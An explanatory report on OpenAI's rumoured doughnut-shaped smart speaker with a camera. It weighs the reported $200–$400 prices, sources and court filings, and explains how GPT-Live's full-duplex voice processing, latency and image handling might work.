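# OpenAI's planned smart speaker with a camera: the $200 to $300 report and what followed

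## What is OpenAI's planned speaker, and who is behind it?

OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, is reportedly developing a smart speaker, an internet-connected loudspeaker with microphones that answers spoken requests. On February 20, 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo and Qianer Liu of The Information, a technology news site, reported that the speaker would be OpenAI's first device, have a camera, and likely cost $200 to $300. MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Speaker Will Be Hockey Puck-Sized and Cost Over $300* (2026) summarizes a later Bloomberg report, from August 2026, which describes a doughnut-shaped device that fits in one hand, has no display, costs around $300 to $400, and has "moving parts that help give it personality." As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not shown the speaker to the public or put it on sale.

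Nearly all of the detail comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI has confirmed none of it. The company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the February report, according to ARY News' *OpenAI developing AI devices including smart speaker, The Information reports* (2026), and it declined to comment on the August one, according to Outlook Business. Its executives have said much less on the record. Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, said in January that OpenAI was "on track" to unveil a first device in the second half of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). In July, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said a "family of devices" was "coming soon" but gave no date, according to Gangwar's *Not just one* (2026).

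The speaker would be OpenAI's first big consumer hardware product, but not its first device. OpenAI was selling a $230 keyboard in July 2026, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device debuted at $230*, found it on eBay for $1,850 soon afterward.

### What a smart speaker does

A smart speaker uses a small chip to check the sound in the room for a wake word, the word or phrase that makes it start processing a request ("Alexa," on Amazon's speakers). When the chip detects a match, the speaker sends what follows over the internet to the maker's servers, where software works out a response for the speaker to play. A smart display is a smart speaker with a screen, and often a camera, so it can also show a recipe or carry a video call.

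OpenAI's planned speaker reportedly has a camera but no screen, which is an unusual combination. The camera on a smart display is mainly for video calls, whereas a speaker without a screen sends the pictures to software. BGR's *OpenAI's First Device Might Have Been Revealed*, drawing on a Bloomberg report from July, describes a camera and other sensors that gather information from the surroundings to help make sense of what a person asks. For example, a speaker with only microphones couldn't judge whether the food in a jar someone holds up has gone off.

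The other difference is the assistant, the software that answers the user. The original versions of Siri and Alexa worked from a list of commands. Software turned speech into text, picked the closest command, and extracted any details that command needed. "Set a timer for ten minutes" became the timer command plus the number ten. A short program written for that command then ran and read out a stock reply. This method is fast, inexpensive to run, and works very well for requests on the list, but any other request gets an apology or, worse, triggers the wrong command.

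A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can respond to requests that no programmer planned for. It has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and it composes a reply piece by piece, based on the conversation so far. To do something in the house, such as switch off the kitchen light, it writes an instruction in a format that another program can run. If someone says "the baby's finally asleep," a good model with access to the right controls could turn down the music. The drawbacks are that the same request can get a different response on a different day, the model can state a falsehood fluently, and each answer takes far more computing than a stock reply.

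OpenAI would not be the first to put this kind of assistant in a speaker. Amazon and Google have both added AI models to speakers they already sold, and in June 2026 Google released a new one designed for its Gemini model. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that critics liked the new Google speaker's more natural conversation but found that it ignored some questions and got confused.

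OpenAI's speaker may offer better conversation than older assistants. It would reportedly run GPT-Live, OpenAI's model for live spoken conversation, which can listen and speak at the same time, according to BGR. Older assistants wait for a pause, process the request, and then answer, and a person who talks over the answer usually has to start again. A model that listens while it talks can stop or change its answer partway through a sentence.

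### How OpenAI came to hardware

The project began with Jony Ive, who ran design at Apple during the iPhone years and founded the design firm LoveFrom in 2019. In September 2023, news came out that OpenAI and Ive were discussing an AI device (Confino, *Blockbuster report of OpenAI's talks with iPhone designer Jony Ive*, 2023). That December, *OpenAI calls in Apple's iPhone design boss* (Gurman, 2023) reported that Tang Tan, an Apple executive, was leaving to join LoveFrom and work on the project.

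Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Ive gave their own account on May 21, 2025, in *A letter from Sam & Jony*, an open letter on the company's website. They wrote that LoveFrom had begun working with OpenAI two years earlier and that the ambitions grew until they "demanded an entirely new company" (Altman and Ive, 2025). Ive founded that company, io Products, in 2024 with Tan and two other former Apple colleagues, Scott Cannon and Evans Hankey. The letter announced that io would merge into OpenAI.

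Altman and Ive did not give a price for io. Journalists, including Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic (2025) in *OpenAI's hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive*, put it at $6.5 billion. Cult of Mac's *Jony Ive, Sam Altman tease mysterious prototype as OpenAI buys io* reports that OpenAI paid in its own stock. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Sam & Jony introduce io* (2025), cites Reuters as reporting that io had 55 people and that the deal valued OpenAI at $300 billion. io had no products on sale, and the reported price works out to nearly $120 million per person.

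OpenAI handed over less than the full $6.5 billion in 2025 because it already owned part of io. Press reports at the time put that stake at 23 percent, which would leave about $5 billion in new stock, or less than 2 percent of OpenAI at that valuation. Paying in stock took little cash, but it slightly reduced existing shareholders' portion of the company.

In a July 9, 2025 update to the letter, OpenAI announced that the io team had "officially merged" with it, while Ive and LoveFrom "remain independent." OpenAI therefore bought the start-up that employed the engineers, but not LoveFrom, the firm that does the designing. People often confuse the two. The title of that same forum thread has OpenAI buying Ive's design firm, an error that the post quoted above corrects, and as late as July 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez was calling io "Ive's design studio."

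### Who does what

Ive and LoveFrom work from outside OpenAI, but they have what he and Altman describe as "deep design and creative responsibilities across OpenAI." A Reuters headline called Ive OpenAI's "creative head," but he and Altman don't mention that title, and their description is more trustworthy.

Tan is the senior hardware figure inside OpenAI. He went from Apple to LoveFrom to io and came to OpenAI with the merger. He is now chief hardware officer, according to *OpenAI Teams Up with Jony Ive to Launch AI-Native Hardware in 2027*, a post on HeyUpNow's company blog. Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* that Apple, Tan's former employer, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI's hardware business depends on stolen trade secrets. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets and has agreed not to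 use the alleged ones while the case goes on.

LoveFrom, a separate company, decides what the product looks like, and OpenAI's device team builds its hardware and software. This arrangement has reportedly caused tension. According to *OpenAI*, the German outlet heise's summary of The Information's February story, LoveFrom is slow to change its designs and gives OpenAI's staff little insight into how it arrives at them. The account is secondhand and comes from unnamed people, and such friction is common. But it would matter more than usual for a small battery-powered device with moving parts, because changing its shape can require changing nearly everything inside.

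Peter Welinder, a vice president and general manager at OpenAI, has supplied the firmest fact about timing. In a court filing on February 9, 2026, OpenAI stated that its first device "will not ship to customers before the end of February 2027," and Welinder added that the company had not yet created any packaging for it, as Complex reported. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026) reports that the case was a trademark suit, which the audio start-up iyO brought after OpenAI acquired the similarly named io, and that OpenAI had originally aimed to ship before the end of 2026. The filing carries more weight than an executive's remark at a conference because a company has good reason to be careful about what it tells a judge, but it gives only the earliest date and does not commit OpenAI to shipping in March 2027.

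### What Altman and Ive say the device is for

Altman and Ive make their public case by criticizing existing computers. They wrote that computers are now "seeing, thinking and understanding," yet people still reach them through "traditional products and interfaces." On OpenAI's podcast in June 2025, Altman said that today's hardware and software "were designed for a world without AI," in a passage Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. The aim, in a phrase The Decoder quoted in May 2025, was to "completely reimagine" how people interact with computers.

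Neither the letter nor the video that went with it describes a speaker. The letter mentions no product, only the hope of making things that "inspire, empower and enable." In the video, Altman said he had taken a prototype home and called it "the coolest piece of technology that the world will have ever seen." Cult of Mac quotes that line with some exasperation at how little else the two men disclosed. The remark is a sales pitch from the buyer of the company and doesn't explain what the prototype did. It is also unclear whether the object Altman took home in 2025 was an early version of the one Bloomberg described in 2026.

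Altman described a slightly more specific design goal in November 2025, one that someone could at least check. He wanted the device to bring "peace and calm," in contrast to the "unsettling" flashing lights and notifications of current gadgets, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*. That goal is in some tension with Bloomberg's later description of a speaker that draws on its owner's emails, becomes more proactive over time, and moves by itself to give "a sense that it is alive." A device that speaks unprompted might spare its owner some phone notifications, but it might also become another source of them, and it would be harder to put away than a phone.

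The accounts also differ on whether the device is meant to replace the phone. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman has said that OpenAI wants a family of products that can replace today's smartphones and computers. ChannelNews' *OpenAI's First Hardware Device Emerges* describes a product meant to complement the gadgets people already own. Both could be right, since they may concern different devices, with the speaker as a modest first step. BGR, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI has five hardware products in development, including a smartphone replacement.

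### Why a software company would want its own device

ChatGPT already runs on phones and laptops, so OpenAI doesn't need a speaker to reach people. Its public explanation is that existing devices are a poor fit for AI. Commentators have suggested several other plausible reasons, but these are inferences.

One possible reason for OpenAI to build its own device is control. A phone's maker limits what an app can do, such as what it may hear when it is closed or which button opens it. The maker may also have a competing assistant, as Apple and Google both do. Owning the device would let OpenAI reach its users without another company in between. ChannelNews lists not depending entirely on hardware from Apple, Microsoft or Google among OpenAI's goals, but it doesn't attribute the point to anyone at OpenAI, so it is best read as commentary. The logic is sound, but the speaker would reduce OpenAI's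 dependence on phones only to the extent that people talk to it when a phone is within reach.

Money is another possible motive. In June 2026, OpenAI filed to sell its shares to the public, and Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that a successful device could lift its prospects. That is a reporter's judgment, and it can't explain how the project began, since the talks with Ive date from 2023.

Tony Fadell, who led the development of the iPod at Apple, argues that OpenAI needs its own device because Apple will never give it the real-world data that ChatGPT needs, according to a Fortune headline. ChannelNews similarly argues that microphones and sensors can gather data that nobody can collect from the open internet.

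"Data" could mean two things here. A speaker can use a picture of the kitchen table to answer a question about what is on it, then delete the picture. Or OpenAI could keep the picture and use it to train later models. The reported camera serves the first purpose, and nothing in the descriptions of the product requires the second. Fadell's argument could apply to either, but training is the use that would make a speaker valuable to OpenAI even if it earned little on each sale. Buyers would also have the most reason to ask about training. Altman and Ive's letter mentions neither use.

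## What did The Information report, and how much of it has held up?

The Information published Palazzolo and Liu's article, "OpenAI Plans to Price Smart Speaker at $200 to $300," on February 20, 2026. Only the first two paragraphs are free to read, so most people know the story through other outlets' summaries. Those two paragraphs contain the best-known claims about the speaker, and the number of sources for each claim varies.

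The Information cites one source, "a person with knowledge of the plans," for its claim that OpenAI had more than 200 people working on a family of devices, which would include the speaker and "possibly" smart glasses and a smart lamp. The price of $200 to $300 came from two people. Palazzolo and Liu called that price "likely," but the headline left that word out.

One of those two people said the camera would gather details about the speaker's users and their surroundings, including objects on a nearby table and conversations "in the vicinity." A camera can't pick up sound, so this description presumably covers the microphones as well. Android Authority's *OpenAI smart speaker could dial up the creepiness with a camera* (2026) interprets it that way, describing a microphone that listens to nearby conversations for context.

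Both people described face authentication, which checks that a face belongs to an enrolled person before allowing an action such as a purchase. They compared it to Face ID, the Apple feature that unlocks a phone when its owner looks at it. A speaker can't recognize a face without a camera, so the second person also indirectly supported the claim that the speaker would have one. The only details that come from a single person are the examples of what the speaker would take in.

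The free paragraphs therefore rely on two or three people, depending on whether the person who gave the headcount was also one of the two who gave the price. That is fairly normal for a story about an unannounced product. But readers don't know who these people are, and someone "with knowledge of" a device could be an engineer who works on it, a supplier, or an employee who only attended a talk about it.

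### The part behind the paywall

MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the rest of the report. It describes an internal presentation in which OpenAI employees heard that the speaker would observe its users and, without being asked, suggest actions to help them reach their goals, such as going to bed early before a morning meeting.

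A presentation to employees is good evidence of what managers wanted in early 2026, but much weaker evidence that the feature works or will be included at launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a $200 to $300 smart speaker* put the bedtime example in its headline, describing a speaker "that tells you when to go to bed," which makes one illustration from an internal talk sound like a main function.

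The reported friction between OpenAI's staff and LoveFrom also seems to come from the subscribers' part. heise summarized the complaint as slow design changes and little openness. MacRumors gives the same complaint and adds that Evans Hankey leads industrial design and that Ive reportedly makes the final call on almost every design choice. If so, engineers who need a change to the casing would have to wait for a decision from someone who doesn't work at their company, which would help explain the complaint. But heise and MacRumors both summarized the same article, so their agreement shows only that The Information printed the claim.

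The earliest shipping date, February 2027, has better support because The Decoder attributes it to Welinder's court filing from eleven days earlier rather than to unnamed sources.

### Why the wave of coverage added so little

Many outlets ran the story within days, but nearly all of them were repeating one article. Reuters asked OpenAI about it, but the company did not immediately respond, which neither confirms nor denies the report. The Reuters text that ARY News carried is one of the more careful versions because it gives the number of sources for the headcount and the price.

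Other versions lost details. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI's First AI Device Could Be a Smart Speaker*, wrote that roughly 200 employees were working on "the device," whereas The Information's source said more than 200 were working on a family of devices. MacRumors wrote that OpenAI "is planning" to charge $200 to $300, which is firmer than the original "likely." Neither slip is serious alone, but a reader who saw the story in five places could easily think that five newsrooms had confirmed it, and in a stronger form than the original.

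An earlier report slightly strengthens the case for a speaker. In September 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Losing Talent to OpenAI* (2025), The Information reported that OpenAI had talked to suppliers about a product resembling a smart speaker without a display, along with glasses, a digital voice recorder and a wearable pin. This came from the same outlet as the February article, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it does show that the speaker was under discussion five months earlier, apparently with companies that might help make it.

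### What Bloomberg added in July and August

On July 14, 2026, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg described the device in much more detail. He wrote that it was a portable speaker with no screen, a rechargeable battery, a camera and other sensors, and mechanical parts that move. A user could take it to the laundry room during chores, to the kitchen for help with cooking, and to a bedroom to play music, according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Gurman on OpenAI’s Upcoming Hardware Product* (2026). It could also stay in one room, plugged in.

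OpenAI apparently doesn't use the word "speaker" internally. The Decoder quotes Bloomberg's report that the company calls the product a "new type of home computer for the AI era." *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relays a list of intended uses, including controlling appliances, playing media, responding to messages and making busy people more productive. Existing smart speakers already do or attempt most of these. The larger differences are the battery, the camera without a screen, and the plan for the device to use its owner's emails and offer information unprompted.

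Gurman's second report, on August 6, added that the speaker would be doughnut-shaped and about the size of a hockey puck, with a premium metal finish. 9to5Mac's *Report shares new pricing and design details about OpenAI’s first device* adds that it should work both in the user's hand and on furniture. According to Notebookcheck, the hole makes the speaker easier to grip and carry with one hand.

Notebookcheck also gives a diameter of about 7.6 centimeters. A regulation hockey puck is three inches (7.6 centimeters) across, so the figure may just be a conversion of Bloomberg's comparison to a puck rather than a measurement of a prototype.

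These reports are more useful than another summary of the February article because Bloomberg cited its own unnamed sources. They are still not fully independent evidence, because few people work on a secret product and both newsrooms could have talked to the same person without knowing it.

The timing of Bloomberg's reports is also somewhat suspicious. Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, four days before the first report, and the second appeared on the day OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. MacRumors (2026) relayed in July that people familiar with the project had told Bloomberg the device was different from anything Apple sold and "unlikely" to violate Apple's trade secrets. Those people probably have some sympathy for OpenAI, since they offered that opinion so soon after Apple sued. A commenter on MacRumors' August summary went further and accused OpenAI of leaking the design to distract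 from the case.

There is no evidence of a deliberate leak. Even if there were one, the sources would have little reason to invent a battery or a doughnut shape, since a false description would be embarrassing once the device was unveiled. The claim that the device resembles nothing Apple has made needs the most caution, because it helps OpenAI in court. OpenAI has made the same claim on the record, saying in August that it was "building something entirely new and different from anything at Apple." That statement confirms that OpenAI is building a product, but not that the product is a speaker.

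### Does it move around by itself?

Almost certainly not. The parts move, and the user carries the device.

The confusion began in July, when Bloomberg's headline, as Daring Fireball reproduces it, called the product a "movable" speaker and the article described "mechanical elements that can move on their own." Some readers took this to mean a small robot that travels around the house. Notebookcheck did so at least in its headline, *Official ChatGPT speaker said to move on its own*.

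The July article supports the more modest reading, that "movable" meant portable and only the mechanical elements moved "on their own." It said the battery would allow the speaker "to be carried from room to room," which would be unnecessary if the speaker could move between rooms by itself.

According to Bloomberg's August report, moving components would show when the speaker is responding, and lights would show when it is listening. This is sensible because a device with no screen can't display a waveform or spinning circle, as a phone can, to show that it has heard someone. The movement is also supposed to give the speaker personality.

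Stuff concluded in August that the earlier rumors of a "movable" device were "entirely overblown." That is a fair judgment of the rumors but a little unfair to Bloomberg, whose two descriptions are consistent. No report explains which parts move or how far, though Notebookcheck describes one possible mechanism, a motor that shifts part of the casing. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) offers only a joke about a pair of flapping lips.

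### More than $300, or $300 to $400?

Bloomberg published both "over $300" and the range of $300 to $400. The URL of its August article, which TechSpot links to, contains the words "costs over 300," while MacRumors, 9to5Mac and TechSpot all take the range from the report. The two don't conflict, since someone evidently shortened the range to fit a headline. The range is the better figure to use because "over $300" sets no upper limit.

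Even the range is tentative. 9to5Mac reports only that OpenAI "has discussed" charging $300 to $400, though headlines such as MacRumors' "Cost Over $300" make the price sound more settled.

The February and August ranges overlap only at $300, and the midpoint rose from $250 to $350, or 40 percent. OpenAI may have raised its target price between the two reports, which would be unsurprising if the metal body and moving parts were added late in the design. Published summaries of the February article mention neither feature. Alternatively, the target may not have changed, and the two newsrooms' sources may have seen different numbers. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

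People outside OpenAI can't treat $200 to $300 as the speaker's price, because The Information published that range a full year before the earliest date the speaker could ship. At that stage, a hardware company normally has only a target price. It picks a price it thinks buyers will accept, subtracts what it and the retailers want to keep, and budgets the rest for parts and assembly. The estimates then start to go wrong, for example when a supplier quotes more than expected, a hinge wears out in testing and needs a more expensive replacement, or a competitor cuts its price.

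The company can respond by removing a feature, accepting a smaller profit or changing the price. Changing the price is the easiest to do late, because it requires no new engineering and can wait until the night before the announcement. So The Information's sources could have been right about the plan in February even if the speaker eventually sells for $349.

Engadget's *OpenAI's ring-shaped smart speaker will reportedly cost between $300 and $400* suggests that the price could also change because OpenAI can now see how people react to the reported figure and revise its plans before launch. This is Engadget's speculation, but publishing a target price does give the company free market research, and much of the early reaction was that the price was high.

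### Two hundred people, or four hundred?

Apple's lawsuit drew attention to a larger staff number. Constantin (2026), in *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing hardware designs*, reported that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. That figure counts former Apple employees at the company, while The Information's 200 refers to the device team, so the larger number doesn't necessarily contradict the smaller one or show that the team had doubled by July.

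Apple's figure can't confirm or refute The Information's, because the two count different groups and nobody has published how much they overlap. The Information's source counted people by what they work on now, while Apple counted them by where they used to work. Only the 400 would include a programmer who left Apple to improve ChatGPT's phone app, and only the 200 would include a hardware engineer who came to OpenAI from Amazon. Tan belongs to both groups.

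Apple also has a reason to prefer a big number, since its case concerns what former employees allegedly took with them. The count could still be right, but it includes former Apple employees who aren't building a speaker, and most of the 400 may have nothing to do with hardware.

The figure of 200 people is plausible. The io purchase brought in a reported 55. By September 2025 OpenAI had also hired more than two dozen people from Apple, sometimes with stock grants worth over $1 million, according to MacRumors' summary of The Information's reporting. Those two groups total around 80, so OpenAI would have needed to add well over 100 more people to reach 200 by February 2026, through faster hiring or by moving its own software staff onto the project. A company of its size and wealth could do that in a few months. But the number still comes from only one unnamed person, and no later report has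 tested it.

### The glasses, the lamp and "Sweetpea"

The Information described the speaker as one of several devices, and the others are much less certain. Reuters relayed that smart glasses probably wouldn't be ready for mass production until 2028. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had made prototypes of a smart lamp but had no clear launch date. MacRumors gives 2028 or later for both products, apparently merging the two statements. It also says that OpenAI's other devices were at an early stage and that the company could still cancel them.

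Summaries of The Information's story differ on whether it mentioned "Sweetpea," the code name for an audio wearable that could compete with Apple's AirPods. The Decoder includes it, along with a stylus called "Gumdrop" and the news that Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, would handle manufacturing. Android Authority said the story did not mention the earbuds from earlier rumors.

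The Decoder probably combined the new article with older ones. TechSpot dates the Sweetpea reports to January 2026, a month before The Information's story, so Sweetpea probably shouldn't count as one of the February claims. TechSpot also notes that court filings describe the Ive-designed device as neither wearable nor in-ear. If so, the first product can't be earbuds, which fits the reports of a speaker, but the filings don't rule out earbuds later.

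The list of devices has kept changing. The February summaries leave out the voice recorder and the pin from September 2025 and add the lamp. By July, Bloomberg counted "roughly five different products," reportedly including the smartphone replacement that BGR described. A company exploring hardware for the first time would be expected to try several ideas and drop some, so a prototype lamp is weak evidence that OpenAI will sell one.

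### The February claims, one by one

In the table below, "supported" means that later reporting or a court filing agrees with the claim, not that OpenAI has confirmed it. "Untested" means that no later evidence bears on the claim.

| Claim in February 2026 | Who was behind it | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first device will be a smart speaker | Two people | Bloomberg also describes a speaker as the first product from the io team; OpenAI's keypad for programmers went on sale earlier | Supported, apart from the keypad |
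| More than 200 people work on the family of devices | One person | None; Apple's figure of over 400 counts former Apple employees in any job | Untested |
| The price will be $200 to $300 | Two people | Bloomberg, August: OpenAI has discussed $300 to $400 | Changed |
| It has a camera that takes in its surroundings | One person directly, and a second by implication | Bloomberg, July and August: a camera and other sensors | Supported |
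| It takes in conversations nearby | One person | Bloomberg describes microphones for talking with ChatGPT, which is a different use | Untested |
| It recognizes faces to approve purchases | Two people | Absent from the main summaries of Bloomberg's August report | Untested |
| It makes suggestions without being asked | An internal presentation | Bloomberg, July: it should become more proactive and draw on emails | Supported |
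| It will not ship before February 2027 | Welinder's court filing, by The Decoder's account | Bloomberg also expects a 2027 release | Supported |
| Glasses will not reach mass production before 2028 | Unnamed in the summaries | None | Untested |
| OpenAI has made prototypes of a lamp | Unnamed in the summaries | None | Untested |
| OpenAI's staff complain about LoveFrom's secrecy and slowness | Unnamed in the summaries | None | Untested |

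The Information got the basic product right, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. Later reports support mainly its broad claims, such as the camera and the unprompted suggestions. The most interesting untested claim is about purchases approved by face, which two people described in February. MacRumors, 9to5Mac, TechSpot and Engadget don't mention the feature in their summaries of Bloomberg's August report. OpenAI may have dropped it, or Gurman may have had nothing new to add, so the omission is only weak evidence that the feature is gone.

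The February claim that the device would use what people say to each other is also not settled. Any smart speaker needs microphones so its owner can talk to it, so their presence wouldn't confirm the claim. Bloomberg describes lights that "show that it is listening," but that could mean the speaker listens only after a request begins, or that it listens for most of the day.

### What has come out since September

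News about the hardware in the autumn of 2026 has come mainly from the courts, and the reported design and price have not changed since August. In October, OpenAI promised not to use the alleged Apple secrets after a judge signaled that an injunction was likely, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets* (2026). In late November, OpenAI filed its own claims, accusing Apple of pressing suppliers to avoid OpenAI's hardware and of using employment contracts to stop engineers from joining the company, according to Constantin's *OpenAI countersues Apple, accusing it of pressuring suppliers* (2026).

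EconoTimes' *OpenAI Accuses Apple of Using Former OpenAI Employee* (2026) reported on November 29 that OpenAI also alleges a former employee looked at sensitive plans for an unreleased product before going to work for Apple. Apple's account may be quite different. The allegation is relevant here mainly because it describes the product as "unreleased." At the end of November, OpenAI still considered its plans secret enough to go to court over them.

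Bloomberg reported in August that OpenAI hoped to introduce the speaker before the end of the year, in line with what Lehane had said in January. By early December, the company had less than four weeks left to do so.

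## How could a speaker see, listen and speak up unasked?

OpenAI hasn't published a design for the speaker. It reportedly plans to use GPT-Live, a voice model it has documented in some detail because the model already runs in ChatGPT and other companies can pay to use it. No report explains how the speaker's parts would work together, but most smart speakers handle the early steps in much the same way.

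Suppose someone is baking with music on. They hold a tray of raw biscuits up to the speaker and ask, "How long do these need?"

### Getting the voice out of the room

Smart speakers usually have several microphones a few centimeters apart. A voice from the left reaches the left microphone slightly before the right one. On a device 7.6 centimeters across, the difference is at most about 0.2 milliseconds, but software can work out the direction from it. In a technique called beamforming, the software then shifts the recordings so that the voice lines up and adds them together, which makes the voice stronger and sounds from elsewhere weaker.

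The loudest sound near the microphones is often the speaker's own music. The device has an exact copy of what it is playing, so it can estimate the echo from the walls and subtract it from what the microphones pick up. This step, called echo cancellation, is especially important for a device that listens while it talks, because otherwise it would keep responding to itself. A portable speaker has to redo the estimate in every new room, and motors inside the casing would add noise near the microphones, though engineers can deal with both problems.

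Next, the speaker must detect that the question is meant for it. With a wake word, the device does this itself. With continuous listening, the device sends everything it picks up to the model, which determines which remarks need a reply. No report specifies which method OpenAI has chosen, though the February claim about nearby conversations suggests continuous listening for at least part of the day.

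GPT-Live doesn't yet seem reliable enough to do this sorting alone. Agora, a company that sells voice networks, tested the model on a phone the day after its launch (*OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It*, 2026). Its engineers played background voices in a noisy room where nobody was speaking to ChatGPT, and GPT-Live answered in 4 of 30 ten-second windows, or about once every 75 seconds. The sample is tiny, and OpenAI has updated the model since. Unwanted answers could be a bigger problem on a speaker, which might spend all evening next to a television, than on a phone, where the user opens voice mode on purpose.

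OpenAI will probably want a wake word, a button or some other way to detect when someone is talking to the speaker. The camera could help, because a person looking at the device is more likely to be addressing it.

In November, OpenAI added a standby mode that makes an idle connection cheaper. The model stops computing after 5 to 60 seconds of silence but keeps the connection open, and it starts again when someone speaks, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Standby can't replace a wake word if two people talking to each other can end it.

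### From a chain of models to one that listens while it talks

Once the question passes the gate, the speaker would send the audio to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of the software that would receive it.

The original ChatGPT Voice was a chain of three models. The first turned speech into text, the second wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. Each had to wait for the one before it. The text also left out how the person had spoken, so the second model received the same word, "fine", whether the person was pleased or furious.

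The second generation, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model that took in sound and produced sound. It kept more of the tone and responded faster, but it still worked in turns. A separate small program, the turn detector, listened for silence to judge when the person had finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that this was difficult because acting too early cuts the person off, while acting too late makes the reply feel slow. If someone paused halfway through a question to look at the biscuits, the system could easily reply before hearing the rest.

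GPT-Live is "full-duplex," a telephone engineering term for a line that carries sound in both directions at once. Sound flows into the model continuously, without passing through a turn detector, and many times a second the model's output determines whether it speaks, stays quiet, interrupts or calls another program. It can also say "mhmm" while the person is still talking.

A language model works on tokens, which usually stand for pieces of words, so a speech model needs sound as tokens too. In the Realtime API, OpenAI's earlier service for developers, each token covers 100 milliseconds of the user's speech or 50 milliseconds of the model's, according to OpenAI's guide to voice costs. A three-second question is about 30 tokens, and a ten-second reply is about 200. OpenAI hasn't published the equivalent figures for GPT-Live.

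GPT-Live handles the conversation and hands difficult work to a second model, a process OpenAI calls delegation. GPT-Live can keep chatting while the second model searches the web or reasons. At launch the second model was GPT-5.5, and developers can now pair GPT-Live with the newer GPT-6 Astra or another company's model. To save time, Uberti and Malkani's system loads the conversation into the second model at the start of a session, before anyone asks a hard question.

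This arrangement is awkward for a device without a screen. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* warns developers that a spoken promise such as "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any work has started. A phone app can show a progress indicator tied to the actual work. The speaker would need to do the same with its lights or moving parts, or its owner could be left waiting for an answer that isn't coming.

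### How long the reply takes

People in conversation usually leave about 200 milliseconds between turns. No public voice assistant is that fast. Agora's engineers played recorded speech to an iPhone 13 through an artificial mouth and measured the delay from the end of the question to the first sound of the reply. They ran 30 trials for each condition.

| ChatGPT voice mode | Typical delay before the first sound | Wrongly stopped talking because of background speech | Answered voices that weren't addressing it |
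|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (chain of three models) | About 5 seconds | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Advanced (one model, takes turns) | About 1.3 seconds | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-Live (full-duplex) | About 1.1 seconds | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

GPT-Live was only about 0.2 seconds faster than its predecessor, Advanced, in a typical exchange, but it was much more consistent. One in ten Advanced replies took 2.3 seconds or longer, while one in ten GPT-Live replies took about 1.2 seconds or longer. After a deliberate interruption, however, GPT-Live took about 1.4 seconds to go quiet, half a second longer than Advanced, so someone who shouts "stop" at the speaker may still hear a few more words. According to OpenAI's guide, instructions can't precisely control when the model stops speaking.

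Agora timed the first sound of a reply, so "let me check that" counts and can make a system seem faster than it is. It did not time the arrival of the actual answer. It also tested only one phone in one place, and it discloses a commercial interest in the subject. Still, these are the most useful public figures because they cover the whole path from a person's mouth to a phone's loudspeaker.

OpenAI's published results are harder to relate to everyday use. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, a test of pauses, interruptions and turn-taking. It also cites Speak, a language-teaching company, which reported that interruptions of its learners fell by almost 80 percent.

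The older chain can take much less than five seconds. StreamingMeme summarizes a developer's benchmark in which the fastest chain produced its first sound in 0.73 to 0.75 seconds. That chain used a very small language model, and its timing isn't directly comparable with Agora's, but the result suggests that much of the delay in ChatGPT's Standard mode came from OpenAI's particular chain. Coping with interruptions and keeping the tone of voice are better arguments for a full-duplex model than speed.

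A speaker at home would add delays of its own. Uberti and Malkani found that sending a session to a distant data center slowed it at several points, so the delay could depend on where the buyer lives. People might also carry the speaker to a room with weak Wi-Fi, such as the laundry room, but that might slow GPT-Live less than it slowed Advanced. When Agora's engineers discarded 10 percent of the outgoing data, GPT-Live slowed by 0.3 seconds and Advanced by 2.4.

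### How a picture reaches the model

GPT-Live can process the spoken question but not an image of the biscuits. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, the model's specification page, lists audio and text as its only inputs and marks images and video as "not supported." The same was true of GPT-Live-1.1 in late November, according to 自由時報. If the speaker uses GPT-Live as it stands, a second model has to process the camera's images.

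GPT-Live's lack of video is less of an obstacle than it sounds. ChatGPT has been able to respond to live video from a phone's camera since December 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI finally launches screen and live video observation for paying ChatGPT users* (2024). In September 2026 video was still a feature of the older Advanced mode, The News International reported in *OpenAI brings plugin to live voice to work in ChatGPT* (2026). But OpenAI said at GPT-Live's launch that it was working to add video "soon," and the speaker won't ship before the end of February 2027. OpenAI could have a version that sees by then, or it could send pictures to the second model.

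Even the second route isn't always available to developers. LiveKit, whose software connects apps to voice models, says its GPT-Live plugin doesn't pass on images, even when the second model could use them. That limit is specific to the plugin, and OpenAI controls every part of its own product.

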